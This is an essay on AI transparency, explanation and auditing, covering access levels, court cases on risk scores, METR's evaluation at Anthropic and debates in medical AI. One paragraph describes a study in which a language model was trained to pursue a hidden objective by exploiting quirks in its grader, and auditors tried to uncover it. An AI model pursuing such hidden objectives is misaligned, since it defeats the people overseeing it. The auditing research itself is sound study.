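Unlike documents, which record what a company believed about its system, logs record what the system did. Kroll argues that developers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is another form of malpractice.

Logs cover only the cases that have come up. An examiner with test access can invent others, such as a loan application from someone with no debts and no fixed address. An audit combines these sources and compares the results with a standard, such as a limit on the difference in error rates between groups. An incident investigation works backwards from a known harm, which is impossible if nobody kept the records.

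### What each level of access shows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues describe how much an examiner can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, she can measure error rates but can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a developer has left a shortcut in a lender's decision tree that approves any application with a certain code in the reference field, and one application in 100,000 has that code. If the examiner submits 10,000 typical applications, she has about a 90% chance of never triggering the shortcut. With white-box access, she could find it by reading the tree.

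Access to a neural network's parameters makes the search for faults much faster, even though the network has no such branch to read. Suppose the examiner wants to know which small changes to a photograph would make a network misclassify it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With black-box access, she could change each number slightly and rerun the network after each change, which takes about 150,000 runs. With the parameters, she can calculate the effect of all those changes at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. White-box access also lets her train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that it doesn't normally display.

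Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to development records and other information about how a company built and deployed its system. An examiner could use these records to check, for example, whether a lender had tested its model on the same applicants it used for training. That mistake makes a model look more accurate than it is, and an examiner might not notice it from the outputs or the parameters. A regulator applying Rudin's proposal could also use the records to see how hard the lender tried to build a readable model.

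Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks in the software that graded its answers, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They asked four teams, who didn't know about this training, to look for anything worrying. Three teams could study the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. Because that team had neither the internals nor the data, the exercise can't show which mattered more.

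### Explanations in place of openness

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that the demand for explanations has made it easier for companies and governments to avoid this kind of inspection. They distinguish a logic of disclosure, in which outsiders see the original documents and data, from a logic of communication, in which the organisation describes what it has kept hidden. Explanations of AI decisions follow the logic of communication, because the organisation chooses what to tell, and it may choose whatever suits it if nobody outside can check the account. People who accept these explanations as transparency start to see disclosure as unnecessary.

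They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what is at stake. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims challenged the system, they were told that officials couldn't access the algorithm's inputs.

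The scandal is strong evidence for openness, but weaker evidence that explanations displace it, because those families got neither explanations nor openness. Busuioc and colleagues were also writing about a draft of the AI Act. Under the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on credit scores, a regulator or court now reviews any claim of trade secrecy, which is one of the outside checks they found missing.

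Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw records are harder to read than a prepared explanation, and they don't expect most citizens to read them. Journalists, academics and campaign groups can read the records on citizens' behalf and raise the alarm, but only if they have access to them.

### A secret score in Wisconsin and an open one in Idaho

American courts have had to decide whether a defendant may examine how a risk score is calculated. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

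Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pointing out that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the scores, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS, but not to let it decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required sentencing reports containing the scores to warn, among other things, that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether such scores treat minority offenders fairly.

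The ruling protects defendants against clerical errors but not against errors in the model. Loomis could have corrected his file if it had listed an arrest that never happened, but he had no way to find out whether COMPAS gave too much weight to his real arrests. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Judges are warned to be careful with the score, but they can't learn from the warnings how far off it might be.

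Idaho took the opposite approach in 2019 with House Bill 118, which covers tools that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The documents, data and records that a builder used to create or validate such a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. A defendant can also review the calculations and data behind her score. No builder or user can rely on trade secrecy to keep the material out of a court case.

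This combination lets a defence lawyer check one client's score and a university statistician test the tool on thousands of cases. But the law applies only before trial, so it wouldn't have helped someone in Loomis's position, whose complaint was about sentencing.

Secrecy of this kind has little to do with complexity. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* examines a tool for assessing offenders in Switzerland. FOTRES doesn't appear especially complex, and people might well understand it if they could see how it works. But a private company owns it, and only its developers have unrestricted access, not offenders, outside researchers or the professionals who use it.

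### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to let a few outsiders see far more than the public can. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. Laws in California and the EU require such companies to disclose some information, but METR, one of the evaluators, got its access by agreement.

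METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, a company's models could improve faster than anyone can make them safe. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.

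Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an investigation in which METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

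Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company used that right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because confidential information could help other AI developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

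Readers can see that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But they can't see why METR thinks AI is the main cause of the acceleration because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Cotra works at METR, but not on this project, and she hadn't seen the unredacted version either.

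The redactions in this case mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to put it together. Honesty would have been enough if METR had only been checking whether a log existed, but well-informed people might disagree about how to interpret this evidence.

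Even so, the access showed METR how close Anthropic's judgement was, which nobody could have known from the public version alone. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was significantly accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the same document, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just below two and a higher figure was considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

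### What secrecy protects, and who could see past it

Companies and governments give four main reasons for keeping systems closed: trade secrets, privacy, gaming and security.

The case for trade secrecy varies widely. The owner of a sentencing tool mainly wants to stop competitors from copying it, which seems less important than a defendant's liberty. Anthropic's reason is harder to dismiss, because people who worry about the pace of AI research also have reasons not to want its methods to spread to other developers. But the redactions also spare the company outside criticism, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed.

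Privacy is a serious obstacle to publishing training data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, draws on jail, homelessness and mental health records. The public should not be able to download these records, but an auditor can still work with them inside the county's offices and publish only totals.

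Some worry that people who know how a system works will game it. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* replies that secrecy may not prevent this, because someone can learn how to influence a closed tool by watching how its outputs change with its inputs. Whether gaming is a problem also depends on what people do to change their scores. A borrower who pays off her debts to improve her score has done what the lender wants. Kroll imagines a model that scores borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which anyone could fool by borrowing a suit. Kroll would reject that model anyway, because nice clothes don't make someone creditworthy.

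Every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and used up a lot of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds a company's most valuable secrets needs security strong enough to protect them.

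These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't justify excluding all outsiders. The usual reply is to give each group access to what it needs. A loan applicant might get her own data and the reasons for the decision, the public a description of the system and its error rates, and a vetted auditor the parameters and development records. Canada's federal government, for example, reserves the right to test proprietary components of its automated decision systems. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can run white-box tests through a controlled interface or in a secure room without taking the parameters away.

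How well a tiered system works depends on its terms. METR's 2026 projects show how much those terms can vary, even for one examiner. Besides the study of research pace, they include a report, produced with four companies, on the risk of agents causing harm inside AI companies, and an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The fourth is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

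| METR project | What METR could examine | What companies could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, including their chains of thought, and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, with no editorial control |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access through an interface | Review and edit it |
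| Misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Research pace | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could say so |

Deep access came with heavy redactions, and the project with no redactions involved much less access. Four projects are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that an examiner who sees more secrets has more to leave out. A policymaker who wants deep access and few redactions has to set the terms instead of leaving them to the company. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted that the check be completed.

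Someone also has to check the evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, but it disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are good. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

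Where the evidence has to stay secret, a second body could review it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. This would add a tier of review without making the evidence public, and legislators, unlike METR, can change the law.

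### Justifying a system to the public

Tiered access leaves most people dependent on experts. In *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on algorithms in government, Pamuk thinks this dependence is a problem for democracy. Experts choose what to explain and what to leave out, and they often come from the companies that built the tools.

Allegheny County has been very open about its screening tool. It published much of its data and methodology, paid for outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Experts with access to this information reached conflicting conclusions. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and said staff had limited their effect by mistrusting the tool's advice. Pamuk complains that the argument stayed among academics, and that the county never publicly defended its choices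 to the families most affected.

Pamuk doesn't think individual explanations would solve this. Suppose the county told parents they could get their child back by moving house and starting mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The advice would give them more power to get what they want, but it would also give officials more power over how they live, and nobody would have to defend the system that produced it.

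Pamuk proposes that governments justify the system as a whole. Officials would have to explain why they set it up, what they told it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. They would have to do this in terms the public can understand and in a forum where people can object. *Transparency as design publicity* builds on Kroll and similarly proposes that explanations should help the public judge whether an algorithm and the decisions based on it are justified.

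The best illustration is Britain's attempt to use an algorithm to award A-level grades, which help to decide university places, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation would have been that such a student needed to rank higher in her class, but this would have been irrelevant and too late to help her. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. People could then see that officials had chosen this aim and which students it had harmed. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned.

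Pamuk credits the government's justifications with making this possible. The justifications probably helped, but students could also see their own grades and compare them with their friends', so there might have been protests anyway. People turned down for a loan or investigated by a child welfare office usually don't all get their results on the same day, as the students did.

An official's justification is also what Busuioc and colleagues call communication, since the people in charge decide what the public is told. If a county claimed that its tool treats poor families fairly, the public would need someone with the data to check. Pamuk's proposal therefore depends on the experts whose authority it is meant to limit. It also suits governments better than companies. Voters can demand that a county defend its priorities, but it's less clear why a private lender should have to justify its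 aims to people who aren't its customers.

### When people can see but can't act

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object that looking inside a system doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Transparency can even do harm if the bad practices it exposes continue and people become cynical. They also doubt that the inside of an algorithm is the right place to look, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. The Allegheny tool's scores, for example, had different effects depending on whether the staff trusted them.

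Busuioc and colleagues would reply that this is a failure of accountability rather than of transparency. Nobody can question an agency about records they don't know exist, so disclosure has to come first. Both sides agree that disclosure isn't enough. They differ over what to fix, and the answer depends on who is scrutinising the system. Under Idaho's law, a defence lawyer who finds a fault in a risk score has a client to represent and a judge who can disregard the score. METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could publish its view that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, but it couldn't make the company act.

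## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

Medicines regulators, unlike METR, can make companies act. They can keep a drug off the market until trials show that it works, and they often approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Some philosophers want governments to treat AI the same way. On this view, a hospital that wants to use a language model to sort patients' messages should have to show that patients do at least as well with the model as without it, but not to explain how the model sorts the messages.

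### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex London uses these examples to argue that medicine already puts evidence of benefit ahead of explanation, and has no good reason to treat software differently.

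Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. This theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. London concludes that when people know little about causes, a careful test is better evidence than a convincing theory.

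Suppose a clinic checks the moles of 10,000 people, 200 of whom have skin cancer. An opaque detector would find 190 of the cancers, while a readable one would find 180 and raise just as many false alarms. If the clinic picks the readable one because doctors can follow it, ten more people go home with an undetected cancer. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless those models benefit patients enough to make up for such losses.

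London doesn't think a high score on one test is enough, though. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and London wants AI systems approved for particular tasks in the same way, after tests on several sets of data and a trial against ordinary care, with further checks once the system is in use. On this account, the danger in the pneumonia project was that a hospital would use the networks for a task nobody had tested, although researchers needed a readable model to discover that danger.

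Many doctors seem to share London's priorities. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), an interview study about software that reads heart tracings, most clinicians said they didn't necessarily need to know how an algorithm reached its answer if its accuracy was high. But Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and patients don't benefit from the extra accuracy if clinicians ignore the more accurate system.

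Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a diagnostic system isn't like a drug. When a doctor prescribes lithium, the doctor makes the decision, not the drug, and can justify it by saying that lithium has helped patients with similar symptoms and that trials support it. London's supporters could answer that a doctor who relies on the mole detector also has a reason, since it found 95% of cancers in its trial. But that reason is the same for every patient, and it is little help with a mole unlike any in the trial, where the detector is more likely to be wrong. Software can warn that a case is unusual, but Buijsman points out that the doctor can't tell from such a warning whether the detector has handled the case sensibly.

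### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that ethicists who made explicability a principle for AI attached it to the wrong thing. In his view, the need for an explanation depends on the harm an act can do. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance. Similarly, a refused loan calls for reasons whether a person or a machine refused it, but a move in a board game doesn't.

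Robbins would therefore let opaque systems do many useful jobs, such as checking emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. One system that does this was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it can't do harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. That is true only if the operators keep listening for the signs themselves, and Robbins concedes in a footnote that they might come to assume nothing is wrong unless the software raises an alarm.

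For decisions that do need reasons, Robbins is stricter than London and would rule out machine learning altogether. Requiring explanations from the model wouldn't help, because of what Robbins calls a catch-22. Suppose an explanation shows that a lender's model turned someone down for being short and living in a certain neighbourhood. The explanation is useful only if somebody at the lender knows that those are bad reasons and that heavy debt would be a good one. But a lender that already knows which reasons are acceptable can write them into ordinary software as rules and doesn't need machine learning.

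But people who can recognise a good reason can't always turn it into a rule. Buijsman replies that people can tell whether someone drives well, and for the right reasons, without being able to write down how to drive. Similarly, a dermatologist would know that a detector shouldn't rely on a ruler lying next to the mole, but couldn't write rules that pick out every melanoma. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that people may agree on which factors matter without knowing how much each should count. The logistic lender, for example, can decide that only missed payments and debt matter, but it needs past cases to arrive at weights of 0.8 and 2. Robbins is still right that a lender with a short list of acceptable factors may not need a more complicated model.

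### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues agree that institutions often owe people reasons, but they don't think the reasons have to describe what happened inside the model. They distinguish a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. An American appeal court reviewing a trial asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't usually ask whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Babic and colleagues want similar reviews of AI decisions, because people can offer normative reasons for a decision even if nobody understands the model.

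Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital would justify his place by comparing his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years of good health he could expect with those of other patients. If all 50 white patients in the queue ranked above all 50 black patients, even though the black patients were younger and healthier, the hospital would struggle to justify his place this way. Understanding the algorithm wouldn't be enough either, because even an algorithm that everyone can follow may not deserve trust. They imagine a simple and otherwise fair one that cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth.

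They would trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. People, not software, would have to make that case. Nobody needs a justification for each trade an automated trading system makes, but a patient waiting for scarce treatment needs one. For decisions in between, people might have to apply for a justification.

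But a good justification can hide a mistake. The hospital could give Tom excellent reasons for his low place even if the model actually put him there because of a mistyped blood test. An appeal court can ignore a judge's private motives because it has the trial record. Tom would need something similar, at least the data about him that the model used.

Elanor Taylor, who doubts that automated systems have reasons to give, would judge them by how their decisions affect people. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, she compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. On that account, people can show that a man treats women badly without proving what he was thinking. Similarly, if a lender's model consistently favours the rich, people can object without finding out how it does so. Taylor admits that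 it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve all the purposes of explanation. It suits questions about fairness between groups, but it is much less useful to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

### Outputs that someone can check

Judging a system by its outcomes works only if someone can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sorts AI outputs on that basis. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a cat by looking at it, and a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. People can judge a move in a game by whether it helps to win. A very strange move helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and people realised how good the move was only as the game went on.

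Nobody can check in this way whether a hiring system has picked the best candidate. Even if the chosen candidate does well in the job, another applicant might have done better, and hiring committees disagree about what "better" means. Robbins treats loan decisions similarly. Text from generative AI cannot be checked as a whole either, because people can verify the facts in it but no single version is the correct one.

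Robbins concludes that post hoc explanations have no ethical value in any of these cases. Once a doctor has the biopsy result, it hardly matters which edge of the mole the detector reacted to, though a researcher might learn something new about skin cancer from it. In hiring and lending, people need to know what a decision was based on, but Robbins doesn't believe that post hoc methods can show this. Robbins advises against opaque models wherever interpretability is required, a position close to Rudin's.

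### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, starts from London's aim of better results and argues that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to them. In most high-stakes uses, a person makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, and people are bad at judging when to follow it.

In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with help from an 86% accurate system, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

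These results are a good reason not to approve a system on its accuracy alone, but they don't show that it has to be explainable. The trials London wants would compare patients' results with and without the system, so they would capture the effects of doctors ignoring it or following it blindly. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results overall, this argument gives no reason to prefer a less accurate one that people can explain. Buijsman also reports that common types of explanation have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions, although a few designed for a specific task reduced blind trust.

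Buijsman's point about correcting mistakes is harder to answer with a trial, because a trial can measure how often a system is wrong without helping anyone correct a particular error. An applicant who accepts the facts but disputes how the lender weighed them needs to know the lender's reasoning. Developers who want to prevent an error from recurring need to know what caused it. The cause was easy to guess when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, but many errors are subtler.

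Other reasons on Buijsman's list don't depend on results. People have an interest in holding the powerful to account, in having their say, and in planning their lives around rules they know.

Buijsman would still allow opaque AI in serious matters, but would give it a different job, because people must be able to explain the final decision. One health insurer let software approve straightforward claims and passed the rest to staff, who assessed them without the software's help. Anyone whose claim failed could get the reasons from the person who rejected it. In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a woman went on to further tests if either flagged it as suspicious. This method caught more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists.

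### What a good average can hide

A system can also do well in a trial and badly afterwards. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out that medical trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and that trial results can quickly go out of date. They see no need to choose between testing and explaining, because developers could use explanations to spot an implausible model and drop it before an expensive trial.

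Average performance can also hide worse results for some patients. Suppose that 180 of the clinic's 200 skin cancer patients have light skin and 20 have dark skin. The opaque detector finds 178 cancers in the first group and 12 in the second, for a total of 190. Dermatologists would have found 162 and 18, for a total of 180. The detector finds more cancers overall, but it misses six more among dark-skinned patients than the dermatologists would have.

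An explanation of a single output probably wouldn't reveal this. Robbins says that a real detector with this weakness is worse at reading moles on dark skin but doesn't use skin colour as a reason for anything. Separate results for each group would reveal the weakness, but only if the trial included enough people. If the detector found 12 of 20 cancers in dark-skinned patients, its true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

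Some decisions have no agreed outcome to test against. Families and doctors sometimes clash over withdrawing treatment, and according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), a key cause is a lack of openness about whether the doctors think the treatment is futile or are rationing it. A more accurate survival forecast might not settle such a dispute, because they can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether those odds justify the cost.

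### A tumour detector and a benefits-fraud flag

Suppose the opaque mole detector finds 190 of the 200 cancers and also flags 980 healthy people. All 1,170 have a biopsy, and the clinic soon knows which flags were right. The healthy people who were flagged have gone through a minor procedure and some worry.

The other 8,830 people go home without a biopsy, and ten of them have cancer. The detector's output is therefore easy to check only when it is positive. If a regulator ordered biopsies for a random 500 of these people, it would more likely than not find none of the ten cancers. The regulator would do better to have the clinic follow everyone for a few years and count the cancers that appear. It would also need separate results by skin colour, photographs from ordinary clinics, and a comparison with dermatologists working as usual. If the detector did well on all these tests, an explanation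 of each flag would add little.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag 500 of 10,000 claimants for suspected fraud. Investigators uphold 300 of the flags, so the office reports that 60% of them are correct. But 120 of those 300 are honest people who couldn't find an old payslip, didn't understand the letter or gave up. The true figure is 180 out of 500, or 36%, but the office can't tell this from its records. If it retrains the software on those records, the software will learn to flag more people like the 120. Nobody investigates the other 9,500 claimants, so the office also doesn't know how much fraud the software misses.

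Banks use similar software to detect stolen cards, and Robbins thinks its decisions don't need explanations. When the software wrongly blocks a card, the bank learns of the error as soon as the customer confirms that she made the payment. A benefits office can't identify errors this way, because it won't accept a claimant's word alone.

A regulator would therefore need evidence from outside the office's normal routine. The office could investigate a random sample of claimants without telling its investigators which ones the software had flagged. If 3% of claimants commit fraud, a sample of 2,000 would include about 60 of them, enough to estimate the share the software catches to within about 12 percentage points. It would also put about 1,940 honest people through an investigation, which is a serious burden. Independent reviewers would have to re-examine some of the upheld cases, with someone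 helping the claimants to find their papers. The regulator would also need the results for each group, and a count of the people who stopped claiming after getting a letter.

Before any of this, the office would have to define the difference between fraud and an honest mistake, and decide how many false accusations it would accept to catch one fraudster. Testing cannot settle either question, so the office would owe the public the kind of justification Babic and colleagues describe.

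Even with all this evidence, the claimant may be the only person who knows that a particular flag is wrong. Her reply can help check the flag, as a biopsy checks a suspicious mole, but only if she knows what the office suspects. If the letter says that her employer reported more hours than she did, she can send in her payslips and reveal an error that the office's own records would never have shown.

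## The view that required transparency should vary with the application

On the graded view, policymakers should set transparency requirements separately for each application, according to whom the system affects and how much harm it could do. A clinic can check its mole detector with a biopsy, but a benefits office may never learn that its software has flagged an honest claimant. A single rule for both might be strict enough to keep a useful detector out of the clinic, or relaxed enough to leave the claimant with no explanation to dispute. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, applies the same idea to human oversight of automated decisions. EDPS (2026) calls for formal, fail-safe procedures where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter ones where it is lower.

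### Six possible requirements

The lightest option is to require no transparency, which seems right for software that sorts holiday photos. A government can require notice that people are dealing with AI, or published documentation of the system's purpose, data and test results. It can also require reasons for each decision, or access for auditors. The strictest option is to ban models that nobody can understand.

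These requirements serve different people, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. A police force could open its software fully to auditors while telling suspects nothing, and a lender can give every refused applicant a good explanation without letting any outsider examine its model. A provider or deployer can give notice, publish documents and admit auditors whatever type of model it uses. Only a duty to give reasons and a ban on models nobody can understand restrict which models it can use, so most of the hard cases involve one of those two.

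### From precise rules to open records

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) compares five policies that range from precise rules about explanations to broad duties of disclosure. American credit law is the most precise and Idaho's law on pretrial risk scores is the broadest. Guidance for banks from the US Federal Reserve, Colorado's rules on unfair discrimination in insurance, and a proposed EU directive on liability for AI fall in between.

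A precise rule makes clear what lenders must do and what regulators can enforce. It can also change which models people build. O'Shaughnessy suggests that the credit rules may have pushed lenders towards models that are easier to understand, and reports that the rules created a market for software designed to satisfy them. An officer at one lender said the rules force developers to ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?"

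Methods of explanation change faster than regulations do, so a rule that named one method could soon oblige lenders to use a poor one. The credit rules have probably lasted since the 1970s because they specify what the letter must contain and let lenders work out how to produce it. O'Shaughnessy also argues that many explanation methods are too complex or too uncertain for the constraints policymakers work under.

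The Federal Reserve's guidance, SR 11-7, is more flexible. It asked banks to arrange "effective challenge" of their models by independent staff with the skill to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. O'Shaughnessy thinks explanation methods suit this approach because several inconclusive tests can together make a good case for or against a model, even if none of them could prove that a bank had met a strict legal standard. The regulator also doesn't have to understand every model. But the guidance isn't binding, and it leaves much of the checking to the bank. O'Shaughnessy warns that, with explanation tools in general, nobody outside can force a change if developers produce the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it.

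Idaho's approach doesn't depend on explanation methods, so it won't go out of date when they do. It also lets outsiders look for faults that legislators never thought of. But nobody has to explain the records in terms a defendant can follow, so she needs a lawyer or a statistician willing to read them.

### Three steps and a cost test

Beaudouin and colleagues propose a three-step method for choosing between such options. The policymaker or developer first considers the context: who will receive the explanation, the conditions they will use it in, how much harm the system could do and what the law already requires. They then identify the available techniques. These include post hoc methods, such as changing the inputs and watching the output, and hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with rules and other human knowledge. Finally, they decide how much to explain about the system as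 a whole and about each decision, and in what form. A plain description of the system is enough for most purposes, but a lawsuit over a serious accident could justify handing over the source code and training data.

A developer who starts with the techniques rather than with the context will tend to offer whatever her software already produces, such as a heat map, and then look for somebody who wants it. Starting with the context can show that no available technique provides what people need.

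Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of costs that explanations impose, including the cost of creating and storing logs of decisions. They argue that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. O'Shaughnessy mentions three possible drawbacks for developers: lower accuracy, exposure of proprietary details and risks to privacy.

Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims a year, and 500 of the refusals are wrong. Of those 500 people, 100 appeal successfully if the refusal letters give no reasons, and 300 do if the letters give reasons. If giving reasons costs €20 a letter, the office pays €200,000 for 200 extra corrections, or €1,000 each, which looks cheap if a wrongly refused claimant would otherwise lose several months' income. A streaming service that makes ten million film suggestions a day would spend €100,000 a day on explaining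 them at one cent each, and a bad suggestion wastes at most a few minutes of a viewer's time.

The test can mislead if it compares only totals. Suppose a short letter brings benefits worth €1 million and costs €200,000, while a long one brings benefits worth €1.05 million and costs €600,000. Both pass, but the extra detail costs €400,000 and is worth only €50,000. It makes more sense to apply the test to each addition separately. Many of the benefits, such as being able to hold an office to account, also have no obvious price, while the costs fall mostly on the company or agency, which will count them carefully. And anyone who thinks claimants have a right to reasons won't accept that the right depends on how much it costs to provide them.

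The House of Lords committee that preferred the word "intelligibility" proposed a much simpler rule in 2018. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. For deep neural networks, it accepted that this might mean delaying some uses until better methods existed. The rule applies either in full or not at all, depending on whether an application's potential impact counts as substantial. It would probably have kept the opaque mole detector out of the clinic, even though the detector found ten extra cancers. The Royal Society was more flexible in its 2019 briefing on explainable AI, arguing that different people need different explanations in different contexts and that explainability may not always be the priority. This position is easier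 to agree with but gives a regulator much less to enforce.

### Canada's points system

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels. The directive covers software of any kind that makes, or helps officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not to one that points members of the public to government websites.

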